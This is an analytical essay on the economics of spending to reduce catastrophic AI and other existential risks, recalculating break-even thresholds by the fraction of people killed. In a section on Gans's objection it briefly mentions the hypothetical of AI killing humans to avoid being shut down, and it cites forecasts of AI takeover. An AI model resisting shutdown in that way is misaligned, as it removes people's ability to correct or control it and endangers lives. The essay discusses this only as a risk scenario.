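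A $10 billion AI program has a much lower bar to clear. On the cautious inputs, a certain catastrophe ten years away that killed every American would be a loss of about $1,174 trillion today (330 million lives at $7 million each, discounted at 7%). The program pays for itself if

**reduction in probability × *f* × $1,174 trillion ≥ $10 billion**

or, more simply, if the reduction multiplied by *f* is at least 1 in 117,000.

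To judge whether a program could achieve that, we have to compare the required reduction with the size of the risk. Ord's 10% per century is about 1.05% per decade. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Spread evenly, those are about 2.9% and 0.016% per decade. The last three columns show the share of the risk the program would have to remove on each estimate (own calculation).

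| Fraction killed (*f*) | Reduction needed | Skeptics (0.016%) | Ord (1.05%) | Concerned (2.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 117,000 | 5.5% of the risk | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| 5/9 | 1 in 65,000 | 10% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 11,700 | 55% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,200 | impossible | 8% | 3% |

Suppose the program would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. It passes if the catastrophe would kill everyone and fails if it would kill five-ninths of people, so the government needs to know which is right. But if the true reduction is 1 in 10,000, the program passes in both cases, and if it is 1 in 500,000, it fails in both. Severity changes the decision only when the true reduction lies between the two cut-offs. The cut-offs for extinction and for five-ninths differ by less than a factor of two, while our uncertainty about what $10 billion of safety research would achieve surely covers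 several factors of ten. The true reduction is therefore unlikely to fall between them. The cut-offs for extinction and for the death of 1% differ by a factor of a hundred, and the true reduction could easily fall between those.

If an AI disaster would kill five-ninths of people, someone with Ord's view of the risk should think the program is worth its cost if it removes about one part in 700 of that risk. A skeptic would need it to remove a tenth, which is a lot to expect but not absurd for a field on which, by Shulman and Thornley's figure, the world was spending less than $100 million a year. If the skeptic also thinks that a disaster would kill only one person in a hundred, even removing all the risk would not justify the cost.

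### What the result rests on

The 0.1-point reduction in risk is the least certain number in the calculation. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that match ours in everything we know and differ in what we don't. They claim the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, which they call "a low bar." But this only restates the probability as a count of worlds, without evidence that the count is right. They say a full defense would need more detail than they had room for.

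To cut the risk by 0.1 point, the package has to remove about one-eighteenth of the total risk of 1.85%. To break even if five-ninths of people are killed, it has to remove only about one-thirtieth. By that comparison, the claim looks reasonable for $400 billion, but it looks weaker if the total risk is lower. If the true risk is a tenth of Ord's figure, the package has to remove a third of it to break even (own calculation).

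Some measures could also do harm. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of their nuclear proposals. AI measures could backfire too, for instance if safety research helped companies build more dangerous systems sooner. When the break-even effect is as small as 1 in 65,000, a modest chance of making things worse could cancel the benefit. The average effect, including the possible harms, has to exceed the cut-off, and it isn't safe to assume a positive effect just because the assumed effect is small.

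A government also should not approve a package because it passes on average. With a ratio of only 1.6, some measures could easily cost more than they are worth while better ones make up for them. Each measure's benefit also depends on which others are already in place. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which safer laboratory practice and a pathogen monitoring network would each halve a 1% risk. Whichever is adopted first removes half a percentage point, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point. They use the example to argue that extra spending soon brings little extra safety, but it also means that an analyst should test each measure after counting the effects of those already funded. AI safety research probably does better under such a test than the package as a whole. Nobody knows whether the package would reduce every risk in the same proportion, but if it did, the AI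 part would lower AI risk by about 0.057 percentage points, and its benefit would be 37 times its cost if a catastrophe killed five-ninths of people (own calculation).

Another problem is that Shulman and Thornley treat Ord's 10% for AI as the chance of at least 5 billion deaths, when it is the chance of an existential catastrophe. Ord's figure therefore includes AI takeovers that leave most people alive but permanently powerless, which theirs should exclude. The error may be small in practice. Greenblatt's guesses about takeover imply that about 51% of people would die on average, and replacing five-ninths with 51% lowers the benefit by only about 8%. But if takeover usually killed very few people, the current-lives case for preventing it would lose most of its value.

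The package is barely worth its cost when the analyst values years of life instead of lives. Health researchers in the United States often use a threshold of $50,000 for each year of healthy life gained. Shulman and Thornley say that this threshold has no special significance and that nobody has updated it since the mid-1990s. Adjusting it for inflation and growth would bring it above $100,000. At $100,000, the package is worth $412 billion, only 3% more than it costs.

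Because the margin is so small, the result depends on the fraction of people killed. The package breaks even at 54%, so a catastrophe that killed half of humanity would not justify it. If everyone died, the benefit would be 1.9 times the cost. If only Americans now alive count, the benefit with five-ninths killed falls to about $329 billion, which is less than $400 billion but slightly more than the itemized cost of $319.6 billion (own calculation). If a year of life is valued at $50,000, the package as a whole fails the cost-benefit test, though Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its measures would still pass. A $10 billion AI program would pass if it could lower the risk by about 1 in 20,000 (own calculation).

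### Milder disasters may be more likely

The tables above lower *f* and keep the probability fixed, which suits someone who thinks a particular disaster would be less deadly than advocates claim. But disasters that leave survivors can be far more likely than extinction, as with the asteroids, and a government that had counted only extinction can add the benefit of reducing the risk of those disasters.

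Shulman and Thornley cite a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. The median respondent saw a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction before 2100 and a 10% chance that one would kill at least a billion people. With a population of 8 billion, the 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. The other 8% covers pandemics that kill at least a billion people but leave survivors, which adds at least 80 million expected deaths. If a program reduced both risks by the same proportion, counting all the expected deaths it prevented would make it worth at least 50% more than counting only those from extinction. If the pandemics that left survivors killed 3 billion people on average, it would be worth two and a half times as much (own calculation).

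Nuclear war is an even clearer case. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is about fifty times as likely as one that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Most of the risk to people alive today therefore comes from wars that humanity would survive.

Shulman and Thornley leave out every disaster that kills fewer than 5 billion people, so their total is too low in this respect. They use COVID-19 to show how much this can matter. Two economists estimated that the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the yearly risk is around 1%. Cutting that risk by a fifth, or 0.2 percentage points, would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than their pandemic measures would cost. Nearly all of the $400 billion can therefore be justified by the risk of another pandemic like COVID-19, without counting extinction or billions of deaths.

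The same step is harder for AI because there are no past cases to count and because one program might not prevent both takeovers and milder disasters. A pathogen monitoring network could detect both mild and terrible pandemics, but research on controlling a superhuman system might do nothing to stop a terrorist from using an ordinary one.

### If the danger is close

Ord's estimates cover a century, and Shulman and Thornley spread them evenly over ten decades. They acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI could be more than ten years away, in which case 1.85% is too high for this decade. They add that people may be better prepared by then, which partly offsets the effect of a later danger period. As of late 2026, many people warning about AI think the danger is much closer than an even spread implies.

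Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, began a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody, including the American president, can stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). On a podcast a few days later, he said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

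Others have given similar numbers for different events. Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote in September that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such figures and that stating a guess as a percentage makes it seem more authoritative than it is. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, might partly agree. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes his estimate of 10% to 20% and his remark that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess." Scribner also points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean a loss of control, so their percentages are estimates of different things.

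Organized forecasts are far lower. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a panel of experts gives a 0.3% chance by 2030, and 2% by 2050, that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. The institute's combined forecast from four leading AI models is 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050, but only 0.01% within 12 months. Christiano's figure for the coming year is a thousand times that 12-month forecast. The two figures are for different events, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap. Christiano thinks a takeover would be reasonably likely, but not certain, to kill many people, and a takeover that killed fewer than 800 million would not count as a catastrophe for the institute.

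The fraction of people killed matters much more if the low risk estimates are right than if the high ones are. Suppose a $10 billion program protects people only for the next year, with a $7 million VSL and one year of discounting at 7%. If the risk is 10%, the program pays for itself by removing about 0.5% of that risk, even if a takeover would kill only 1% of people. If the risk is 0.01%, the program has to remove 5% of it when the catastrophe would kill everyone and 46% when it would kill a tenth (own calculation). People who trust the low forecasts therefore need to discuss severity before deciding to act, which people who share Christiano's view hardly need to do.

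The date of the catastrophe also affects who benefits from preventing it. Someone born in 2030 is not alive today, but would lose almost a whole life in a 2035 catastrophe. The later the catastrophe, the more of its victims will have been born after today. The table shows how much of the benefit goes to Americans alive today if the package cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, for catastrophes at different dates. It keeps the $7 million VSL and the 7% discount rate, and assumes that the catastrophe kills five-ninths of the population, except in the last column. The 80% share at ten years is from Shulman and Thornley. The other shares assume 3.6 million births a year and no migration (own calculation).

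| Years until the catastrophe | Share of saved life-years that goes to people now alive | Benefit to people now alive | Fraction killed at which $400 billion breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | $1,160 billion | 19% |
| 3 | 94% | $970 billion | 23% |
| 10 | 80% | $517 billion | 43% |
| 30 | 53% | $88 billion | none, even at 100% |

If the catastrophe is three years away, nearly all of the benefit goes to people who already exist, and discounting reduces it by less than a fifth. A government that cares only about its living citizens then has almost as much reason to act as one that also counts people born in the meantime. If the catastrophe is thirty years away, the package fails if only current lives count, even if everyone would die, mostly because of the 7% discount rate. At 3%, it would pass if the catastrophe killed at least 80% of people.

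A closer danger can also weaken the case, because the measures need time to work. A wastewater network takes years to build, and a research grant awarded next spring might produce nothing useful before a takeover that summer. Christiano's most urgent proposal is for AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can keep the results from being stolen, which he thinks would take at least several months. This is not a spending program, and its main drawback would be delay.

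## How much to spend: Jones's model and its critics

Shulman and Thornley checked whether the benefits of a $400 billion package covered its cost. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, instead looked for the best amount to spend. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP every year is worthwhile in most of the cases he tried, even with no weight on future generations. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year.

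Jones assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone. But the person in his model cares about their own death but not anyone else's, so the model is easy to adapt to a disaster that leaves survivors.

### The spending rule

In Jones's model, one person represents the whole population and divides their income between consumption and safety over the next decade or so. AI then either kills everyone or doesn't, and the danger never returns. The more the person has spent on safety, the lower the chance of extinction. Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI, having asked in an earlier paper whether they should.

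The person should move money from consumption to safety until the last dollar does as much good in one use as in the other. A dollar of consumption brings a little enjoyment now, while a dollar of safety makes it slightly more likely that the person will live out the rest of their life. From this condition Jones derives a rule with three factors:

**share spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life**

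Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum, which means that 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. For the size of the risk he takes 1% over the next two decades. He measures the value of remaining life in years of consumption. Officials value an American life at about $10 million, and the average American consumes $56,000 a year, so the value is about 180 years' worth. The product is

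**0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%**

and the person should spend about 1.8% of their income on safety.

### From 1.8% to 15.8%

In the full model, each extra dollar of safety spending reduces the risk by less than the one before. The baseline risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Each year's GDP spent on safety would halve the removable part that remains, so the first would lower the risk to 0.75% and the second to 0.625%. Jones assumes that the danger is ten years away and that the person is 40 and expects to live another 40 years. They will have 30 years left when the danger arrives, so he reduces the value of their life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting at 1% a year, that is worth about 120 years of consumption.

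With these inputs, Jones finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, enough to remove two-thirds of the removable risk. The next table shows how his results change when he varies one input at a time. The figures come from the March 2025 version of his paper.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP, each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
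| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Modest concern for future people | 29.5% |

The best budget is lower if the money is less effective, because there is less reason to spend it, and also if the money is more effective, because a smaller sum is enough. For the last row, Jones adds one future generation as large as today's population. He values each of its members at twice the remaining life of a living person, because they would have their whole lives ahead of them.

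Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values. For example, the risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of them, because the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

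Jones argues that spending on this scale has a precedent. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed home to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. He admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount. At the same ratio of lost GDP to risk, a 1% risk of death would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years (own calculation).

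The Covid-19 comparison doesn't depend on extinction. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills 30% of people gives a person a 0.3% risk of dying, even though more than five billion people would survive the disaster. But Covid-19 mainly killed older people, so its victims each probably lost fewer years of life than the victims of an AI catastrophe would.

### A decade of spending, a year of income

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with Jones's other numbers. He calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 0.6 of a year's GDP to the average person. Paying 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, so the person is paying far more than the safety is worth to them.

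A mismatch of units seems to be the cause. In the formula that produces the results, spending is a share of ten years' income, but the value of life is a multiple of one year's consumption. This makes life look ten times too valuable relative to the money spent. A dollar calculation supports this. Jones notes in slides from August 2025 that, at the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person, which is less than a year's consumption of $56,000.

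Putting everything in the same units has the same effect as dividing the baseline risk by ten. A person facing a 1% risk of extinction now spends nothing, because even the first dollar spent on safety buys only about 42 cents' worth of survival. Only a 10% risk would justify the 15.8% spending that Jones reports for a 1% risk. Optimal spending would be zero in about five-sixths of the simulations, instead of a third (own calculations, the last one rough).

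The three-factor rule holds up better. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's GDP spread over the decade, so it comes to 0.18% a year, or roughly $55 billion for the United States (own calculation). That is still hundreds of times what the world was spending on AI safety, by Shulman and Thornley's figure.

The rule and the full model now disagree because they make different assumptions about the first few billion dollars. In the rule, effectiveness stays at 0.01 however low spending is, so the first dollars reduce risk a lot and some spending is always worthwhile. In the full model, the first dollars are only slightly more effective than later ones, and under Jones's baseline all of them are rather ineffective. Spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, would lower the risk by about 1 in 87,000 and prevent about 3,900 expected American deaths, worth $39 billion at $10 million each (own calculation).

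Jones calls spending $100 billion "straightforward to justify." To be worth that much to Americans, the money would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 34,000, which is 0.3% of a 1% risk. The required reduction would be 0.6% of the risk if the catastrophe would kill half of humanity, and 3% if it would kill a tenth (own calculation). Those targets don't seem impossible for a field with so little money, and the first projects could easily do better than Jones's curve implies.

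A forum post about Jones's result is titled *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, meaning by a factor of more than a thousand. One commenter asked how much risk reduction each dollar was supposed to buy. The commenter noted that people working to reduce AI risk often accuse each other of increasing it, and that a sudden $100 billion a year might increase it too.

### If some people survive

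The person in Jones's model doesn't care how many others die. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and would kill half of humanity, the person's own risk is 0.5%, the same as from a 0.5% chance of extinction. For that risk, Jones calculates that the best amount to spend is 8.3% of GDP, down from 15.8% for a 1% chance of extinction. In general, the probability in his formula becomes the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the fraction killed, *f*.

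The table applies this to other values of *f*. The middle columns use Jones's formula as he wrote it, and the last column uses it with the units matched (own calculation).

| Fraction killed (*f*) | Jones's formula, 1% risk | Jones's formula, 5% risk | Matched units, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 0.75 | 12.7% | 29.7% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 25.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 18.2% | 0 |
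| 0.1 | 0 | 8.3% | 0 |

With matched units, the answer is zero in every row if the risk is 1%. If the risk is 10%, the answers are the same as those in the column for Jones's formula at 1%.

Spending reaches zero when the first dollar no longer buys a dollar's worth of survival. Jones's approximate test multiplies the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (0.5) by the number of years (10) and the value of removing all of that risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). If the product is below 1, the person should spend nothing. The baseline product is 3, so *f* can fall to about a third before spending stops. His exact formula gives a product of 4.2 and a cut-off of 0.24. If the risk is 5%, the two cut-offs are a fifth as large, about 0.07 and 0.05. With matched units, the exact cut-off at 5% is 0.47 (own calculation).

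As in the cost-benefit tests, the fraction killed matters least when the risk is far above the level at which spending becomes worthwhile. In the third column, the budget falls by about a fifth if the catastrophe kills half of humanity instead of everyone. In the last column, where the risk is much closer to that level, it falls by more than nine-tenths.

The cut-offs also depend on Jones's choice of curve. Under the three-factor rule with constant effectiveness, spending falls in proportion to *f*, so the person would always spend something. $55 billion a year becomes about $28 billion if half of humanity would die, and $5.5 billion if a tenth would die (own calculation).

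This translation leaves out the survivors' losses. Counting them brings the budget for mass death closer to the budget for extinction. Under Jones's assumptions about how much people value consumption, if survivors had to live on half their income for the rest of their lives, the best amount to spend would rise from 8.3% of GDP to a little over 10% (own calculation), and counting their grief would raise it further.

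Concern for future people justifies spending more to prevent extinction than to prevent mass death. If everyone dies, Jones's future generation never exists, and the best amount to spend is 29.5% of GDP. If half of humanity dies but the survivors' children rebuild the population, the future generation may lose little, and the best amount could be as low as 8.3%. Once the units match, even Jones's modest version of this concern can determine whether any spending is justified. At a 1% risk of extinction, a selfish person would spend nothing, while one who also values one future generation would spend about 5% of GDP (own calculation).

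### A much richer future to lose

Jones values the life people have now, whereas Growiec and Prettner value the life people might have if advanced AI went well. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, published in *Economic Modelling* in 2026), they imagine a planner who acts for humanity and compares two futures. In one, AI is certainly safe and consumption grows by up to 40% a year. In the other, growth is the same but AI might kill everyone. They then calculate what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to have the safe future.

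The share is 87.5% for a 10% chance of immediate extinction, with growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%. Even for a 1% chance of immediate extinction followed by a 1% chance fifty years later, people would give up at least 10%. Growiec and Prettner consider these numbers cautious because they assume people are less averse to risk than most studies find.

With their assumptions, people would give up a share 1 − *e*<sup>−20.8*p*</sup> of their consumption, where *p* is the risk of immediate death. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, *p* is 10% and they would give up 87.5%. If it would kill half of humanity, *p* is 5% and they would give up 65%, and if it would kill a tenth, *p* is 1% and they would give up 19% (own calculation). The share stays high when *f* falls to a half because people who would already give up most of their consumption at a 5% risk have little left to add when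 the risk doubles.

The 20.8 comes from two assumptions. Growth of 30% a year contributes 10. The other 10.8 is the value of life at today's level of consumption, which they assume is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth nothing. That makes a year of life worth 10.8 years of consumption, compared with about 4.5 in Jones's model. With Jones's value of life and ordinary growth of 1.75% a year, people would give up 40% of their consumption to avoid a 10% risk of extinction, and 22% to avoid a 10% risk that half of humanity dies (own calculation).

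Those shares are still enormous, partly because the planner counts consumption in every future year, including years after everyone now alive has died. Discounting at 3% gives those years less weight but doesn't ignore them. The shares also measure the value of complete safety, and Growiec and Prettner don't estimate how much safety any amount of money would buy. Their conclusion that the world spends far too little on AI safety therefore depends on the same missing estimate as Jones's.

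### What Americans have paid to stop asteroids

At the conference where Jones presented his paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agreed that society should invest much more in reducing the danger. But she questioned whether the value of a statistical life (VSL) can measure what people would pay to prevent extinction. To use it, Jones has to assume that the loss from extinction equals the sum of the losses from each individual death. People might not see it that way, so she looked for evidence in what governments have spent on another threat to the whole planet.

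NASA began serious work on deflecting asteroids in 2015, and in 2022 it changed the path of one that was big enough to destroy a city but posed no threat to Earth. Chevalier puts the total cost at a generous $3 billion. She estimates that an asteroid that could cause civilization to collapse strikes about once in 700,000 years. One that could destroy a city strikes about once in 20,000 years, with a 2% chance of hitting the United States. Together these risks come to about 2.4 in a million each year.

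She guesses that the work has halved this risk. Over ten years, that is a reduction of 12 in a million, or about 4,000 fewer expected deaths in a population of 340 million. Dividing $3 billion by 4,000 gives roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses. Europe has spent about half as much per person as the United States, and European estimates of the VSL are about half as high, so Europe falls short by a similar factor. Other countries have spent almost nothing.

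The result depends heavily on the fraction of Americans killed. Chevalier's calculation treats every strike as killing all Americans, even one that destroys a single city. If a city strike killed a million people, it would add almost nothing to the expected deaths, and the implied value of a life would rise to $1.2 million. If the larger asteroid killed half of Americans, the value would be $2.5 million. If it killed one in six, the value would be about $7.5 million and the gap would disappear (own calculation).

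Other corrections could raise or lower the figure. NASA practiced on a small asteroid and may have done much less to reduce the danger from a large one, in which case each life saved cost more. But Chevalier counts only ten years of protection from work that she thinks has lowered the risk permanently, and counting more years would lower the cost per life. Her estimate is good evidence that governments have not been paying several times the ordinary VSL to prevent extinction, but weaker evidence that they pay a tenth of it.

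Even if the gap is real, it has more than one possible explanation. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, and she cites the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who questions whether extinction is bad at all. Or people may care a great deal but find it hard to judge whether a government is doing enough about a risk of a few in a million. A 2023 Pew Research Center survey fits the second explanation better. Only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defense, and 60% wanted that work to be a top priority.

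The two explanations have opposite implications for AI policy. If people really want to spend little, an official who applies the full VSL to extinction is overriding their wishes. If they misjudge small probabilities, the official is giving them what they would want if they understood the risk, which is much of the purpose of cost-benefit analysis. Misjudgment seems even more likely with AI, because astronomers can count asteroids and there is no similar count to inform estimates of AI risk.

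### Leaving it to other countries

Chevalier also objects that a country can't keep the benefits of its spending to itself. During the pandemic, people who stayed home lowered their own risk most, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Road safety works the same way. But a country that prevents AI from causing extinction saves everyone, including people in countries that paid nothing.

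Suppose ten equal countries face the same danger, and a $10 billion program would save lives worth $40 billion across all ten. Each country's share of the benefit is $4 billion, so none would buy the program alone. If each paid $1 billion, each would gain $3 billion on net. But any one country could gain more by refusing to pay while the other nine funded the program, which is known as free-riding.

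A program that passes Shulman and Thornley's test is still worth buying for America alone, even if the rest of the world gets protection for free, because free-riding doesn't reduce the benefits to Americans. It does threaten spending beyond that level. Smaller countries have more reason to wait for others, and if the United States expects them to contribute, it has a reason to wait too. Asteroid defense has gone roughly this way, with two rich governments paying for nearly all of it.

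Free-riding is probably a worse problem for extinction than for mass death. When a catastrophe leaves survivors, a country can try to protect its own people by stockpiling food, protective equipment or vaccines. Those measures lower *f* at home, and the country that pays for them gets most of the benefit. Stockpiles would not protect any country from a takeover that killed everyone. A government that looks after only its own citizens therefore has more reason to prepare for a disaster than to help prevent one, even when prevention would save more lives per dollar worldwide.

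Spending on research may at least leave other countries no worse off. Limits on AI development are harder, because a country that slows down gives its rivals a chance to catch up. Chevalier worries that some rivals would respond by taking more risks, especially poorer countries that need the economic gains more. She points out that asteroid defense has also produced cooperation, such as a European mission to inspect the asteroid that NASA hit. But countries don't give up profits by deflecting asteroids, as they could by limiting AI.

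AI companies face a similar problem. Jones told Gilson (2026) that each company keeps racing because it expects the others to carry on whatever it does, and thinks it may be safer than they are. The minister whose lecture the Australian Treasury published adds that a company keeps the profits from a more capable system, while its safety work also helps its rivals.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models such a race, in which companies divide their resources between speed and safety. When the market is large enough, they race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. Giving each company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, and makes it more or less dangerous depending on the size of the market. If a government paid companies to do safety research, some of the money could therefore go into speed. Jones suggests funding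 safety research with a tax on AI chips, which would at least make racing more expensive.

### Would AI have a reason to kill us?

The economist Joshua Gans accepted that the calculations implied very large spending but doubted the danger. He wrote that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that nobody will do that because AI is too valuable. He argued that this also makes the risk smaller than people think. In the story he heard most often, AI kills us because it fears that we will shut it down. But if we find AI too valuable even to slow down, we are unlikely to threaten its existence, so it has no need to kill us.

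*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the related objection that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. If either objection is right, it lowers the probability in Jones's rule but does not change the value of life. Under that rule, someone who put the risk at 0.1% rather than 1% would spend nothing.

But Gans's argument covers only the case where AI kills people because it fears them. In Greenblatt's scenario, people die as a by-product of AI's industrial expansion. AI's value to humans would not prevent those deaths, because they depend on whether humans are valuable to AI. Humans also don't act as a single group, so one government might try to destroy an AI that most people want to keep running.

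Gans thinks the more serious risks come earlier, when AI is strong enough for malicious people to do great harm with it. Jones includes that danger too, giving the example of a virus ten times as deadly and as contagious as smallpox. His model treats it as another way for everyone to die, but an engineered pandemic would be much more likely to leave survivors than a hostile superintelligence would. To the person in the model, a 4% chance of a pandemic that kills a quarter of humanity is just as bad as a 1% chance of extinction, and would justify the same budget if money worked equally well against both. Money might work better against the pandemic, since vaccines and protective equipment already exist and nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence.

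## When the same money could save lives elsewhere

Jones values a life at about $10 million because American policymakers do. Charities that hand out malaria nets save a life for a few thousand dollars, so a program can pass a government's cost-benefit test and still save far fewer lives than the same money would if spent on nets.

The best-known estimates of the cost of saving a life come from GiveWell, an American nonprofit that looks for charities that do the most good per dollar. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists four programs, whose average cost per life saved from 2022 to 2024 ranged from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. In its 2025 accounting year, GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million to programs that it expects to save 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 each. The true cost is somewhat lower, because some of the money went to grants that were not mainly meant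 to prevent deaths (own calculation).

If saving a life elsewhere costs $5,000, the official American value of one life would be enough to save about 2,800. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* raised this objection to Jones, using a value of $10 million and so a ratio of 2,000. The person who posted the paper agreed, but thought Jones was addressing policymakers, who count American lives at standard values.

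The right comparison depends on who is spending. If an American safety agency doesn't fund an AI program, the money will probably go to another domestic program or back to taxpayers, and neither is likely to save a life for $5,000. A donor can buy malaria nets instead, and so can a legislature deciding on foreign aid. Lifland, whose doubts about the current-lives case appeared earlier, was writing for donors and people choosing careers, and he thought they should compare AI safety with the best opportunities anywhere in the world.

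The donor's test is stricter than Shulman and Thornley's, but by much less than a factor of 2,800, because a donor who counts Africans saved by nets must also count Africans saved by AI safety. If a catastrophe would kill five-ninths of people, their $400 billion package costs $2.2 million per American death prevented on their cautious inputs, but only about $90,000 per death prevented among 8 billion people worldwide. To pass their test, a $10 billion AI program must lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 117,000. To match a charity that saves lives for $5,000 each, it must lower the risk by 1 in 4,000, about 30 times as much (own calculation, without discounting for the donor).

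On Ord's estimate of the risk, the program would have to remove 2.4% of it over a decade to match the charity, or 4.8% if the catastrophe would kill half of humanity. The skeptical forecasters put the risk at about 1 in 6,000 per decade. If they are right, the program could not match the charity even if it eliminated the risk (own calculation).

### Lewis's estimate

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis asked what preventing extinction is worth on a person-affecting view. This view holds that an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who already exist or will exist whatever we do.

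The world had 7.6 billion people at the time, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If they all died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, or 1 in 10,000 each year. He also assumed, following a paper on biological threats, that spending $1 billion a year would cut the risk over the century by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%.

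With those numbers, $1 billion saves 247,000 years of life, at about $4,000 each (own calculation). Lewis used ranges instead of single values and got a mean of about $9,200 per year of life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. His mean is probably higher because the cost per year of life is very high in cases where the money achieves little.

Lewis thought this was a good buy but not the best one. It compares well with what rich countries pay for extra health care, as the American threshold of $50,000 to $100,000 per year of healthy life shows. But global health charities do far better. The Life You Can Save, which also recommends charities, reports an average of $100 per year of healthy life for its health programs, about a ninetieth of Lewis's figure.

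If the catastrophe would kill half of humanity, Lewis's estimated cost doubles to $18,400 per year of life saved (own calculation). That is still cheap by the standards of American medicine but far more than the charities need to save a year of life, so his conclusion doesn't change.

Lewis wrote that a lot depended on how far money reduces the risk, and that his inputs were on the cautious side. One commenter instead supposed a 1 in 10 chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion of research would remove a hundredth of that risk. This works out at $125 per life, compared with about $300,000 using Lewis's mean (own calculation). Another commenter had worked on a model that implied about £2 per year of healthy life, but now thought the figure should be at least 10 to 100 times higher.

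A third commenter would not have been surprised if work to prevent extinction were ten times as valuable once smaller catastrophes were counted, because the same work often makes those less likely too. For a program that does prevent both, a tenfold gain would lower the cost per life saved far more than dropping the claim of extinction would raise it.

### Lifland's table

Four years later, Lifland compared several causes, counting only current lives. His figures are rough guesses from 2022, and he presented them as such.

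| Use of the money | Cost per life saved, 2022 guess |
|---|---|
| Preventing existential catastrophes in general | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI safety | $375 |
| Animal welfare (converted to human lives) | $450 |
| Preventing engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

For AI, he started from an old estimate by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. He took this to mean 1% of the existing risk, which would lower Ord's 10% estimate to 9.9%, and assumed 30 years of spending. With 8 billion people, the $3 billion total would prevent 8 million expected deaths, at $375 each.

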